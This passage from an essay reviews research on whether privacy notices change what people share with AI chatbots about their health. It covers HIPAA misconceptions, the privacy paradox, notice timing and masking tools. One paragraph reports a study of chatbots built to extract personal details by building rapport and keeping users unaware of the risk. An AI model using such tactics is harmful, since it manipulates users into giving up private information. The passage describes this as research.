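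Even so, premise 1 is probably still true, because it requires only that "many" users be mistaken. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health. If a third of those users are mistaken, they make up about 11% of all adults. Even at the bottom of the interview range, they would make up nearly 6%, which is well over ten million people. The case for warning everyone is weaker, because if the one-third guess is right, two out of three notices would go to people who do not hold the mistaken belief, though some of them would still learn something.

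A pollster could cheaply narrow the range by asking a representative sample of chatbot users whether federal health privacy law *does* limit what the company can do with what they tell the chatbot, and including "not sure" among the answers.

### What people read into a privacy notice

People can also get the mistaken belief from privacy notices. In Turow's survey, 33% thought that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information without permission, and another 23% didn't know. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier work by Turow in which 75% were mistaken, so the error may have become less common. They also describe research by Kirsten Martin, who found that people read privacy notices as more protective than they were. Her respondents assumed that the notice promised what they already expected of the company. The woman who had not read ChatGPT's terms but assumed they promised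 confidentiality, as her therapist had, seems to have done the same.

This is a problem for a just-in-time notice, which is also a privacy message. Someone who glances at a box containing the words "health", "privacy" and "HIPAA" might feel reassured, so the notice has to put the word "not" where a hurried reader will see it.

People may also misunderstand how much HIPAA protects them where it does apply. *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data*, an interview study of patients and caregivers, found that most wrongly believed HIPAA protected them from unwanted disclosure of their health information. If people overestimate what HIPAA does in a hospital, then telling them "HIPAA does not cover this chat" will make them think they are giving up more protection than they are.

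Even people who read an app's privacy disclosures may not learn whether it shares their data. When KFF Health News looked at about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026, it found several whose store listings denied sharing identifiable data with advertisers while their privacy policies described doing so. Two companies responded that their policies were wrong and promised to change them.

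### What a conversation gives away

A user who knows that HIPAA does not apply might leave out her name, date of birth and hospital, and then talk freely. Ten of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed took precautions, and most of those ten did something similar. One woman, aged between 65 and 74, asked the chatbot to treat her as "a 65-year-old woman in a book", which still revealed her sex and approximate age.

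Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tried to measure how much a conversation reveals about the person having it. They could not easily do this with real chats, because they would have needed each user's medical and personal history to check the answers. So they made up the conversations:

1. They took 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey, with 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Each profile covered 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, medication and history of counselling.
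2. They gave each profile to a Claude model and told it to play that person talking to a chatbot. It was to write briefly and casually, treat personal information as private, and deflect questions that felt too sensitive.
3. A GPT model played the chatbot without seeing the profile. The simulated user sent about 12 messages per conversation on average.
4. A GPT model then read each finished conversation and made up to three ranked guesses about each attribute, which the researchers compared with the profile.

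The model had enough evidence to guess about 9 of the 21 attributes (43%) per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Multiplying 43% by each of these accuracy rates gives the main result, that someone with access to the conversation could recover 33% to 41% of the profile. In the worst case, the model correctly inferred that the user was a married 43-year-old mother who worked in a hospital, had anxiety and depression, and had been in counselling within the past year but was no longer in it.

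The researchers also picked out six especially sensitive attributes, all related to mental health. The model got at least one right in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 45%. Conversations with more distressed users revealed no more than the others, and long conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

The figure of 239 is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts an attribute as exposed if any of the three guesses was right. One of the six attributes, the distress score, has only three possible values, so a model that listed all three could not be wrong. But dropping the distress score would not lower the figure much, because the model identified the user's mental health conditions in 228 conversations.

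A more serious limitation is that the study does not separate what the model inferred from what the simulated user told it. A user who types "my therapist thinks it's anxiety", for example, has told the model about both the therapist and the anxiety. The 33–41% figure includes such disclosures, so the share that the model inferred could be much smaller.

The simulated users also differed from real people. Wang and colleagues compared them with clients in HOPE, a collection of real counselling transcripts. The totals were almost identical, at 9.03 attributes per conversation for the simulated users and 9.11 for the real clients, but the kinds of information were not:

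| Attribute | Simulated users who revealed it | Real counselling clients who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |
| Pregnancy status | 0% | 28% |

Suppose real users revealed each fact as often as the counselling clients did, and the model guessed just as accurately. By a rough calculation, it would then identify their mental health conditions on its first guess in about 55% of conversations, down from 93%. It would get their age right in 76%, up from 41%, and their sex in 86%, up from 25%. So the study probably overstates how much chats reveal about people's diagnoses and understates how much they reveal about their age and sex.

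Even this correction is imperfect, because the HOPE clients were talking to human counsellors. A language model may also be better at interpreting hints written by another model than hints written by a person. Real chat logs avoid both problems. About a fifth of the ChatGPT conversations that Zaman and Hoque collected contain health information, but that figure doesn't measure what a reader could work out about people from what they wrote.

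Despite these limits, the study shows that the simplest kind of warning can miss revealing messages. Software that looks for names, dates and record numbers would find little to flag in a message about crying after night shifts and missing a former counsellor. Yet that message suggests an occupation, a symptom and a history of treatment. If the user is logged in, the company can also connect the message to her account, whatever she leaves out of the text. Leaving out her name still helps if the text later leaks without her account details.

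Advice to remove names could backfire by making people more willing to share. The ten people who took precautions told Kwesi and colleagues that doing so made them feel far more comfortable opening up, which the researchers connect with earlier findings that people disclose more when they feel in control. So a notice that people can leave out their names should not suggest that the rest of the message is then safe to share.

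Wang and colleagues propose that the chatbot end a chat by showing the user what the conversation may have revealed, separating what she said from what a model could infer. They have not tested this and leave open whether it would change what people do. The summary would come too late to keep anything from the company. Producing it would also mean recording guesses about her health that might otherwise never have existed, so the company would need to delete them once she had read them.

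## Whether people who keep sharing have already made their choice

A sceptic can accept that many people are wrong about HIPAA and still think the notice pointless. People say they care about privacy and then give their data away for very little. On this view, they have already shown what they want, so they would understand the notice and carry on as before. If so, the second half of premise 3 fails.

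Scholars have long argued that people who keep sharing personal information online have already made their choice, and they usually make this argument to oppose regulation. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, collects several examples. Eric Goldman wrote in 2002 that consumer behaviour "will tell companies what level of privacy to provide". James Cooper thinks most people are comfortable exchanging information for free services, and wants the FTC to bring fewer privacy cases.

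The privacy paradox is the gap between the concern people state about privacy and what they do to protect it. The name comes from a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, though researchers had noticed the gap some years earlier. The term describes the gap without explaining it, so one can accept that the gap is real without concluding that people don't care about privacy. To show that the gap exists, researchers have to compare what people say with what the same people do, ideally with the same information and recipient.

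### The experiments behind the paradox

In Germany, Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch asked people to buy a DVD from one of two online stores. Both stores required a name, a postal address and an email address. One charged a euro less but also required the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other also required a year of birth and a favourite colour. Nearly all the participants chose the cheaper store, although 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information and 75% said they had a very strong interest.

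When the researchers also tried equal prices, buyers showed no preference between the stores, according to Ignacio Cofone's *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026). This is harder to explain than the first result, because a buyer who minded sharing her income even slightly could have avoided it without paying more.

Other studies have measured how much people would pay for privacy. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked people about Gmail at a time when Google scanned the content of emails. Solove reports that people rated automated scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for a service without it, and the median among those was $15 a year. But such amounts depend heavily on the question. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found that people would pay about $5 a month to keep their data private but wanted $80 a month to give that privacy up, so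 their results could be used to argue either that people hardly care about privacy or that they care a good deal.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports the field study that is most troubling for anyone who favours a notice. The study grew out of a project that offered Bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To hold the money, students had to pick a digital wallet, and the wallets differed in how far they exposed transactions to companies, the government and the public. The researchers listed the featured wallets in random order, and the small difference in effort this created affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. The researchers also offered some students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses, and the offer sharply reduced the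 share who protected their friends' privacy.

Athey and colleagues also found that telling students more about the privacy trade-offs did not make them less likely to act against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information made them more willing to give up data. The researchers conclude that safeguards based on notice and choice are unlikely to work.

This is evidence against a health notice, but it is inconclusive. The students were comparing unfamiliar wallets, and learning more about their trade-offs is different from learning that a law one relied on does not apply. Experiments with privacy notices are a better test. The result about reassurance applies more readily, since hurried readers may find a health notice reassuring too.

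### A caution from the KFF poll

KFF's poll of 1,343 US adults in early 2026 found that 77% worried about medical privacy with AI, and that 41% of AI health users had uploaded medical information. These percentages describe different groups, so comparing them can create an apparent paradox in which most people worry about privacy but many upload anyway.

But the 77% is a share of all adults, while the 41% is a share of the third of adults who had used AI for health, so the uploaders make up only 13% of all adults. The 23% of adults who did not say they were concerned could include every uploader, so possibly nobody acted against a stated concern.

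KFF found that 65% of uploaders were concerned, so there is a real gap between what people worry about and what they do. But it involves only about 8% of adults, and only a quarter of uploaders were "very concerned". The estimate is also rough because it rests on fewer than 200 people.

Even these people may not have contradicted themselves. KFF asked whether they were concerned now and whether they had ever uploaded anything, so some may have started to worry afterwards. Others may have been worried at the time but thought the AI's answer was worth the risk, just as a patient can worry about an operation and still be right to have it.

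### Why people share despite their concern

People may keep sharing because they think the benefit is worth the privacy risk. Having a worrying lab result explained is very valuable, and the risk may be small, so someone who understands both can sensibly go ahead. Researchers call this weighing of benefit against risk the privacy calculus.

In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults to read two scenarios each, such as having anaemia and asking a chatbot about the symptoms, or having an eating disorder and sending it a photo of a psychologist's letter to summarise. Participants then rated the chatbot's benefits and risks, and how likely they would be to share information such as their medical data. With both ratings in the same model, people who scored one standard deviation higher on benefits were 0.46 standard deviations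 more willing to share, while the same increase on risks made them 0.18 less willing. The sensitivity of the condition made no significant difference to willingness.

The risk score averaged ten worries, only one of which was a leak of private information, so it does not show that privacy counts for less than half as much as usefulness. People who already like chatbots may rate the benefits highly for that reason. The participants were imagining an illness, which Beets and colleagues acknowledge may differ from having one. On average they were not keen to share, scoring 2.61 on a five-point scale.

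Some of the benefit comes from the chatbot not being a person. More than a third of KFF's health users said a major reason they used AI was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) links deep disclosure to seeing the AI as both non-human and similar to oneself in structure. It reports an odds ratio of 11.35 and calls this an "eleven-fold increase in disclosure likelihood", which overstates the effect. If 10% of people would otherwise have disclosed something, an odds ratio of that size would raise the share to about 56%. That is still a large effect, and it could explain why people who know about the risks share anyway.

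A notice only interrupts people who have made an informed choice to share, but those who keep sharing may not have made one. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about how they weighed the risks and benefits of disclosure. The users traded off privacy, usefulness and convenience, but mistaken ideas about how the system handled their data limited their understanding of the risks. Someone who wrongly believes that HIPAA applies has underestimated the risk when deciding to share.

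A second explanation is that relief now outweighs a risk that may arrive years later. Economists call this present bias, and its usual sign is that people reverse their preference when both options are delayed. For example, a person might choose $100 today over $150 in a year, but prefer the $150 if both payments were delayed by three months.

Cofone points out that when a risk is unknown, it can be rational to prefer a smaller payment now to a larger one later, but to prefer the larger one if both are delayed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whoever promised the money is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to have a 50% chance of going bankrupt every three months. The $150 due in a year then has a 53% chance of arriving and is worth about $80, so $100 today is better. If both payments are put off by three months, the $100 is worth $75 and the $150 about $77, so the preference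 reverses without any weakness of will. Someone who has no idea whether her medical information will leak, or how much a leak would harm her, may likewise have good reason to give that risk less weight than getting an answer tonight.

The two accounts predict different behaviour. People who fear their own temptation will pay to commit themselves early, while people who lack information will pay to delay the decision. To test this, Cofone offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks gift card if they let him publish their name and favourite drink on a website, or a $5 card if they did not. They could decide at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. Some lost $1 from either card if they waited, and others lost $1 if they decided at once. All the cards arrived at the same time.

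| Group | Private card, chosen at once | Disclosure card, chosen at once | Waited to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding at once costs $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that uncertainty drives these decisions more than temptation does, though the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. He relies heavily on the jump to 61%, but those people got an extra dollar for waiting and may simply have wanted the money. A cleaner comparison uses only people who gave up a dollar to get their choice. About 14% paid to keep their options open and 10% paid to lock in the private card, a difference that could easily be chance.

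The experiment also provides little evidence about temptation in a health chat, because no card arrived for two weeks and Cofone deliberately chose information that could not hurt anyone. He accepts that people may be tempted to use an application that then collects their data, which is closer to what happens when someone wants a medical answer. A notice might help a hurried person by making her pause. If Cofone is right about uncertainty, it would help more if it gave her definite information and she could still change her mind later. He argues for both clearer information and a right to have data deleted.

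The third explanation is ignorance, which is where a notice can help most. Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban studied people whom a well-known survey scheme labels privacy "pragmatists" or "unconcerned". According to Solove, these people knew less about the rules than the privacy "fundamentalists" did, and tended to believe in protections that did not exist. When pragmatists learned the truth, their choices moved closer to those of the fundamentalists, so some of the apparent indifference came from misunderstanding the law.

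The conversation can encourage such mistakes. Zaman and Hoque describe research on a "trust-your-doctor heuristic", in which people come to treat a chatbot as if it were a licensed professional. Someone who does this has not accepted the risks of sharing information with a technology company, because she is not thinking about the company.

But knowledge does not always change behaviour. In a 2019 study of app downloads, Susanne Barth and colleagues found that even people with technical backgrounds and an above-average understanding of privacy intrusions would not pay for privacy. The participants already knew about the risks, so the study doesn't show how people react when they discover they were wrong. It does suggest that some people will learn the truth and still not think privacy is worth any trouble.

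The fourth explanation is resignation. Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick interviewed young people who knew many of the risks of social media but thought privacy violations were inevitable. They had some reason to think so, because Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading every privacy notice relevant to one person would take about 201 hours a year. Solove, who has spent his career on privacy, admits that he gave up opting out of mailed catalogues because more kept arriving.

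Someone who assumes that companies will do as they like with her data will only have her suspicion confirmed when she hears that HIPAA does not apply. She might be more interested in a specific step that works immediately, such as leaving out her name, but a notice will probably do little for people who have given up on privacy.

No study has sorted people who use chatbots for health into these four groups, and one person could belong to several. But if about a third of them think HIPAA applies and another third have no view, ignorance could partly explain why most of them keep sharing. That is enough to reject the claim that they have all made an informed choice, but not to predict how many would choose differently.

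### What sharing reveals about what people value

Solove thinks the privacy paradox rests on a mistake in reasoning. His example is a shopper who tells an online bookstore the name of her favourite book for a $1 discount. Her choice shows only that she thought the risk of telling this shop, on this occasion, was worth taking. It doesn't show that she values her privacy, or even the privacy of that one fact, at a dollar. If the book were an attack on her employer and her boss asked for the title, she would want far more than a dollar to reveal it.

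Surveys, by contrast, tend to measure how people feel about privacy in general. Someone can consistently value privacy highly and still make a risky disclosure, just as she can value the right to vote and stay at home on election day. She also doesn't give up all her privacy by sharing. She expects the shop to keep the information secure and not to use it against her, and these expectations are part of why the discount seemed worth it.

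People's concern about health data varies with who receives it. In a separate poll, KFF found that 75% of adults would worry about the privacy of their information in a health app run by a technology company, compared with 52% if a hospital or other provider ran it. So when the woman pastes her lab report into an assistant, she has not agreed to whatever the company might do with it. If she believes the company has the same privacy duties as a hospital, she has not judged the risk she is actually taking. On this point, Solove's argument supports telling her.

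Solove's argument is most persuasive when survey questions are vague, but KFF's was fairly specific. It asked about medical information given to AI tools, and most of the people who had uploaded such information were concerned, so their worry and their behavior were about nearly the same thing. Only Solove's distinction between risk and value still applies here, since these people may have cared about their privacy and still thought the upload was worth the risk.

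Solove's other argument gives less support to a notice. He objects to what he calls privacy self-management, meaning laws and designs that protect people mainly by giving them information and choices. He argues that people cannot judge the risks because the harm often comes later, when a company combines one harmless-looking fact with many others. They also can't manage their privacy with each of the thousands of organisations that hold their data. When they don't use the choices they have, commentators cite this as proof that they never cared. He would rather have the law regulate how companies collect, use and transfer data.

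He also doubts that better information changes much. In a 2011 experiment led by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, shoppers bought a vibrator from sites that did or did not display information about privacy protections. They paid an average of $15.88 with the information and $15.26 without it, a premium of only 4%.

A just-in-time notice is a form of self-management that takes little effort, since the woman does not have to look anything up. Solove's criticism applies more strongly to a company that keeps her chats for training and uses the notice as an excuse, on the grounds that it warned her and she carried on. Protective defaults would require no effort from her, but they would not correct her about HIPAA. Solove himself accepted in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that making the decision for people denies them choice even more directly.

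### Someone who needs an answer tonight

Suppose it is eleven at night and the woman has just read something frightening about antidepressants in pregnancy. Her next tablet is due, and her clinic doesn't open until nine. Many people turn to AI for similar reasons. KFF found that 65% of those who use it for health said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Kwesi and colleagues describe sharing under this kind of pressure as "emergency privacy trade-offs".

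Solove's first argument holds up well here. Pasting in the whole report shows how badly she wants an answer, but almost nothing about whether she would let the company keep the report for years or train a model on it. She might share the same information if she knew all the facts, and she could be right to. Neither the company nor a critic of privacy law could fairly call her sharing indifference to privacy.

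His second argument is also right about her position. She is in no state to work out what someone might infer from her records in 2035, and if a notice required her to do so before she got an answer, she would have to decide when she is least able to.

Some privacy decisions are easier. If the interface warns her before she presses send, she can delete her name in a few seconds and lose nothing, because it doesn't affect whether the drug is safe. She doesn't have to estimate any risks to see that this is worth doing. She can wait until morning to decide whether to delete the chat or change her training settings, although the company will hold her report in the meantime.

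If she reads the notice and sends everything anyway, we can't tell from her decision alone whether the notice failed. She may have ignored it, or given up on privacy long ago. Or she may have understood it and decided that the tablet mattered more.

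## Whether a notice at the moment of sharing changes what people share

Premise 3 is that a notice at the moment of sharing would correct people's mistaken belief and let them act on what they learned. For the notice to work, the woman with the lab report has to see it, understand it, send something different because of it, and end up better off. Researchers have measured the first three effects, though seldom together, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. For example, someone can repeat a notice word for word and still send everything, or delete her name because a button made it easy without ever learning what HIPAA is.

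Losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people notice a message, 60% of those understand it, and 10% of those then change what they send. That is 36 of every 1,000 people. A better design that got 90% to notice would raise the total only to 54, but it would double to 72 if 20% of those who understood the message changed what they sent.

### When and where the notice appears

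Schaub and colleagues describe privacy notices by their timing, their channel, the control they give the user, and whether they use text, sound or something else. An app can show a notice at set-up, just in time, when the context changes, at intervals, all the time, or only on request. The notice can appear on the screen the user is already using or through a separate channel, such as email. It can block the user until they respond, offer a choice while letting them carry on, or leave the choices on a separate settings page. A sentence about HIPAA at the end of an assistant's answer appears on the right screen at nearly the right time, but it gives the user no controls.

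In *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices* (2015), Rebecca Balebako and colleagues tested whether people remember a privacy notice better when they see it at a different time. People tried a history quiz app and saw the notice in the app store, when the app started, while they played, or afterwards. The researchers later asked them what it had said. People remembered it significantly more often if they had seen it during play than in the app store, and redesigning the store version narrowed the gap but did not close it. This is good evidence that timing affects whether people take in a notice, but the experiment did not measure whether they shared less.

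Serge Egelman and colleagues measured behaviour in *Timing Is Everything?* (2009) by having shoppers in a laboratory buy items from websites with different privacy ratings. How much extra the shoppers would pay for privacy depended on when the ratings appeared. They also gave the ratings more attention when the purchase was sensitive, which is encouraging for a health notice. But these shoppers could buy from another website. People who use an AI assistant can seldom switch to one that HIPAA covers, so their practical choice is what to leave out.

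*Designing Reflective Thinking-Based Contextual Privacy Policy for Mobile Applications* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to phone apps, using privacy policies that appear piece by piece at the point of risk. It divides the user's encounter with such a policy into experience, reflection and action. A health notice that only states the law would leave the action to the user.

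### How a notice loses its effect

A privacy notice can lose its effect within seconds, even when people have read it. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Idris Adjerid and colleagues told some students that only other students would see their answers to personal questions, and told others that faculty would see them too. The notice about faculty should have made students more guarded. The researchers found that small distractions, including a 15-second delay between the notice and the questions, could mute this effect even though the real risk stayed the same.

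A notice at sign-up is unlikely to work by that standard. Even if a notice appears with the woman's first health question, its effect may have worn off when she uploads the report five minutes later. Adjerid and colleagues also found that people judge a notice against the one they saw before, so the same protection can lead them to share more or less. If a company advertises extra privacy for its health feature, people may respond to the word "extra" without knowing how much protection they had before.

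The conversation can also weaken the notice's effect. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment with chatbots designed to extract personal details. The most effective ones used reciprocal social strategies and kept users' awareness of the risk low. The experiment also found a significant gap between people's awareness of privacy risks and what they disclosed. Ordinary assistants are not designed to do this, but a warm, interested reply just below the notice might still undo some of its effect.

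People tend to pay less attention to a warning they have already seen, which limits repeating the notice as a remedy. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second viewing and kept falling, but it fell less when the warnings changed their appearance. In work published in 2013 and 2014, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that people also kept noticing the important text in a dialog box if they had to move the mouse across it before continuing.

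If an assistant warned users every time they disclosed health information, the median user who donated ChatGPT logs to Zaman and Hoque would have seen about sixteen notices. That user would probably have stopped reading them by the third or fourth. Changing the design each time, or requiring an action before the user can continue, might hold attention but might also annoy users who understood the first notice.

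A notice can also lead people to share more if it makes them feel in control. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte and colleagues gave some people more control over whether their personal information would be published. Those people became more willing to reveal sensitive information, even when the risk that others would see and use it had gone up. A health notice that lists settings could have the same effect, particularly if those settings do less than people think. Turning off model training, for instance, does not stop the company from storing the chat.

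### The case against mandated disclosure

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more generally, in the paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), that requiring organisations to give people information is one of the most common forms of regulation and one of the least successful. They say it works only if lawmakers choose the right information, organisations present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it to choose better. They think the demands on the reader are mostly unrealistic, because people dislike making unfamiliar decisions and avoid them when they can, often for sensible reasons.

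They add that disclosures fail because there is too much to read. A single one can be too long to absorb, and even a short one competes with all the others a person sees in a day. Lawmakers can easily require a disclosure and feel that they have dealt with the problem, which makes a stronger measure less likely. Solove similarly criticizes laws that leave people to manage their own privacy.

The usual proposal for improving privacy notices is to make them shorter and clearer. Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested this in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). They showed people different privacy notices before asking them about their sexual behaviour. Some notices followed the best advice on plain design, and one looked like a warning label. Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on what people understood, what they were willing to share, or what rights they thought they had.

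That result gives reason to doubt that a two-sentence notice would change what people share, because it concerns a short warning shown just before people shared intimate information. But people filling in a survey may trust the researchers whatever the notice says, and they have little reason to hold a firm belief about which law applies. Someone who thinks HIPAA covers her chat has a specific mistaken belief that one sentence could correct, though she might not share less as a result.

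Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint that notices accumulate applies to a health notice, since the same chat may already carry a statement that the assistant is an AI, a medical disclaimer and perhaps a crisis referral. Their complaint about length barely applies. How far the rest of their case applies depends on whether the reader can do anything useful with the information. An assistant's developer is also freer than a legislature to drop a notice that doesn't work.

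### Tools that let people change the message

The most detailed evidence on chatbots comes from *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026). Ten computer science students did everyday tasks in a simulated ChatGPT, such as sorting emails and searching a nine-page housing contract, without knowing the study was about privacy. In the first session they used the plain chatbot. One to four days later they did a matching set of tasks with the researchers' privacy panel, which offers to mask names and similar details before the user sends a message.

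Without the panel, eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. One of the others left out a few details early on and then stopped, and one hardly used the chatbot. Nobody used the privacy settings. With the panel, three students masked everything it flagged, five masked some of it, and two sent all of it unchanged. After seeing the panel at least once, four also began removing details themselves before pressing send.

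This is a large change, and it concerns what people sent, which is better evidence than what they say they would send. But every student had the panel in the second session, so practice or a growing suspicion about the study's purpose could explain part of the change. They probably don't explain most of it, since the panel put the masking buttons in front of people who had masked nothing before. A bigger worry is how far the result would carry over to real use. The students were handling supplied documents while sharing their screens, and the detector could recognise every name, address, phone number and date of birth in those documents, making it more accurate than any detector in ordinary use will be.

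The researchers designed the panel not to flag health and financial details, so that they could see whether people would protect these unprompted. Only one student looked for sensitive details that the panel had not flagged, and the paper does not report whether any of these details concerned health. Four others noticed unflagged details, such as a bank account number or an insurance ID, or said there might be some, but did nothing about them. The panel had a warning at the bottom that its list might be incomplete, and two of these four students praised the warning.

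A prompt about names does not make people more careful in general. Some may assume a detail is safe to share because there is no warning about it in the panel.

One task resembled the situation of the woman with the lab report. Students had to work out the cost of having teeth removed, using a six-page insurance document and an email from the doctor. One student copied the insurance document starting just below his name and explained, "As long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine." But a few of the other details in the document, taken together, can identify someone as surely as a name.

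When students chose to send something the panel had flagged, their most common reason was that the chatbot might need it. Eight of the ten reasoned this way at some point, and some shared the information to avoid even a slight risk of a worse answer. They had no good way to judge that risk. A notice for health chats could help by telling people which details don't affect the answer. For example, the sample notice in the first section says the assistant doesn't need a name.

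Some students also treated one precaution as a reason to skip another, as Brandimarte and colleagues' work would suggest. One turned off model training and memory, then stopped masking anything because he trusted the company's promise not to train on his chats. Another had masked most of the important details and so left training on. A third said she would opt out of training but changed her mind after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues point out that this description stresses the benefits of opting in and does not immediately mention privacy risks. If a notice sends people to a settings page, the company's wording there can undo the notice's effect.

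Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, ran a larger and better-controlled experiment. They recruited 188 people in the United States and assigned them at random to one of three groups. A chatbot then interviewed each person about using AI in job interviews. The groups differed in what people could do after the interview, and those who would be able to edit knew this beforehand:

- 66 people submitted their transcripts without a chance to edit them.
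- 62 could edit their transcripts freely.
- 60 could edit freely and also saw personal details underlined, with an offer to replace each one with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase.

People who saw the underlining removed 41.2% of the personal details in their transcripts. People who could edit freely, without suggestions, hardly edited at all. Li and colleagues recorded only 24 edits in that group, against 148 among people who saw suggestions. The number of details in the free-editing group rose by 2.6% because some people expanded their answers, but with so few edits, that increase could be chance. Although free editing did not reduce the details people shared, both groups rated their sense of privacy control at about 4 out of 5 and were equally confident about what they had shared.

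People who shared more personal details at the start also had more left after removing some. The quarter who shared the fewest began with an average of 3.5 each and removed 62% of them, while the quarter who shared the most began with 13.3 and removed 36%. By a rough calculation, that left about one or two details each in the first group and eight or nine in the second.

This study did not test a notice at the moment of sharing, because the editing came after the interview. Li and colleagues deliberately kept warnings out of the conversation to see how people would naturally disclose information, and they mention a chilling effect as one risk of reminders given while people talk. In a commercial health chat, a tool like theirs would act after the company had received the message. Participants also had little at stake. Everyone in the two editing groups agreed to hand over their unedited transcripts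 as well when asked, so their edits may reflect tidiness or willingness to accept a sensible suggestion more than a strong wish to hide anything.

Li and colleagues found no significant loss in the quality of the answers, which they scored for relevance, clarity and specificity with the help of a language model. But they measured quality from the point of view of a researcher, who can understand an interview without knowing which school someone attended. Missing details can matter more when someone asks an assistant for medical advice, because it cannot say whether an antidepressant is safe in pregnancy without knowing which one it is.

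*Rescriber* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that problem because its tool does look for health information. The tool is a browser extension that highlights personal details when the user stops typing in ChatGPT, then lets her replace them or make them more general. When ChatGPT's answer uses a placeholder, the extension puts the original word back. In the paper's example, a student asks how a friend with an alcohol allergy should handle a drinking party. She masks the friend's name but keeps the allergy, since the answer depends on it.

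Twelve people tried two versions of the tool, one using a large commercial model and the other a smaller model that can run on a laptop. Each person worked through a supplied example and a conversation of their own. On average, they masked about three or four details in an email or a letter to a therapist and 30 in a dataset, but only 1.3 in their own prompts. People may protect themselves less than they protect strangers in an exercise. Being recorded may also have lowered the figure, because many had real medical or legal prompts that they were too uncomfortable to show, and brought less sensitive ones.

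Participants most often masked names, places and times. A language model rated the answers to the masked and original prompts about equally good for most attempts, except in data analysis, where a table full of placeholders confused ChatGPT. This is some evidence that people can remove identifying details without getting a worse answer, though the study had no group working without the tool. All twelve participants had said beforehand that they worried about privacy, and eleven already tried to limit what they shared.

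Zhou and colleagues also tested the two models on a separate set of prompts, where the large one found 88% of the personal details and the small one 63%. In the interviews, people removed about twice as many details with the large model as with the small one, yet their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. With only twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, if people can't tell the two models apart, they will feel about equally safe with both, even though the small one missed about three times as many details in the test.

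### Notices that only inform

All the tools so far combine information with a button, so it is hard to know whether the information contributes to their effect. One hint comes from a list of questions and answers in the students' panel about what counts as sensitive and why it matters. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues report in their companion paper that two students opened the list and one read some of it. The students had learned from the part of the panel they used. At least a week later, all ten could describe a way of masking details, up from three before the study, but their views on what is sensitive had hardly changed. The list was at the bottom of the panel and opened in a second window, and one student took it for instructions, so a more prominent version might have done better.

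*CLEAR* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool much closer to a pure notice. When it detects sensitive information in a message, it summarises the relevant parts of the company's privacy policy and describes what could go wrong, but doesn't offer to edit anything. In two small studies, with 13 and 15 users, it improved people's understanding of data practices and privacy risks. This improvement supports the first half of premise 3, since those subjects are harder to understand than a single fact about HIPAA. The studies also measured what people said they intended to do, but that is little evidence for or against the second half. The tool doesn't look for health data, so it would need changes before it could help the woman.

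*Casper* (Chong, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a browser extension that runs on the user's own computer, has the alert that most resembles a health notice. The extension automatically replaces names and other identifiers with substitutes. For medical and legal topics, it shows a warning that the user must acknowledge before sending the message. The paper's example is a message that mentions dizziness and morning nausea at the tenth week, which reveals a pregnancy without using the word.

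Chong and colleagues tested the extension on 4,000 synthetic prompts, and it identified sensitive topics with 89.9% accuracy. They report that asking the model about several topics at once cut its accuracy from 96.6% to 32.4%, so the extension checks for each topic separately. These figures show that software on a laptop can recognise a health message, but they don't measure what people do when the box appears. People may well learn to ignore a box that appears on every medical message and can't be turned off.

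A newer trial, *Safety Nudges* (2026), tested messages that alert people to risks while they use a chatbot, and compared answers from different weeks. Its researchers acknowledge that they, too, did not establish any change in later behaviour, and that differences between weeks might have come from the tasks people happened to bring or from knowing they were in a study about risk. They also could not fully separate trust in the chatbot from confidence that came from having the nudges. Their system sends conversation data to an outside auditing model, which would be a drawback in a privacy tool for health chats.

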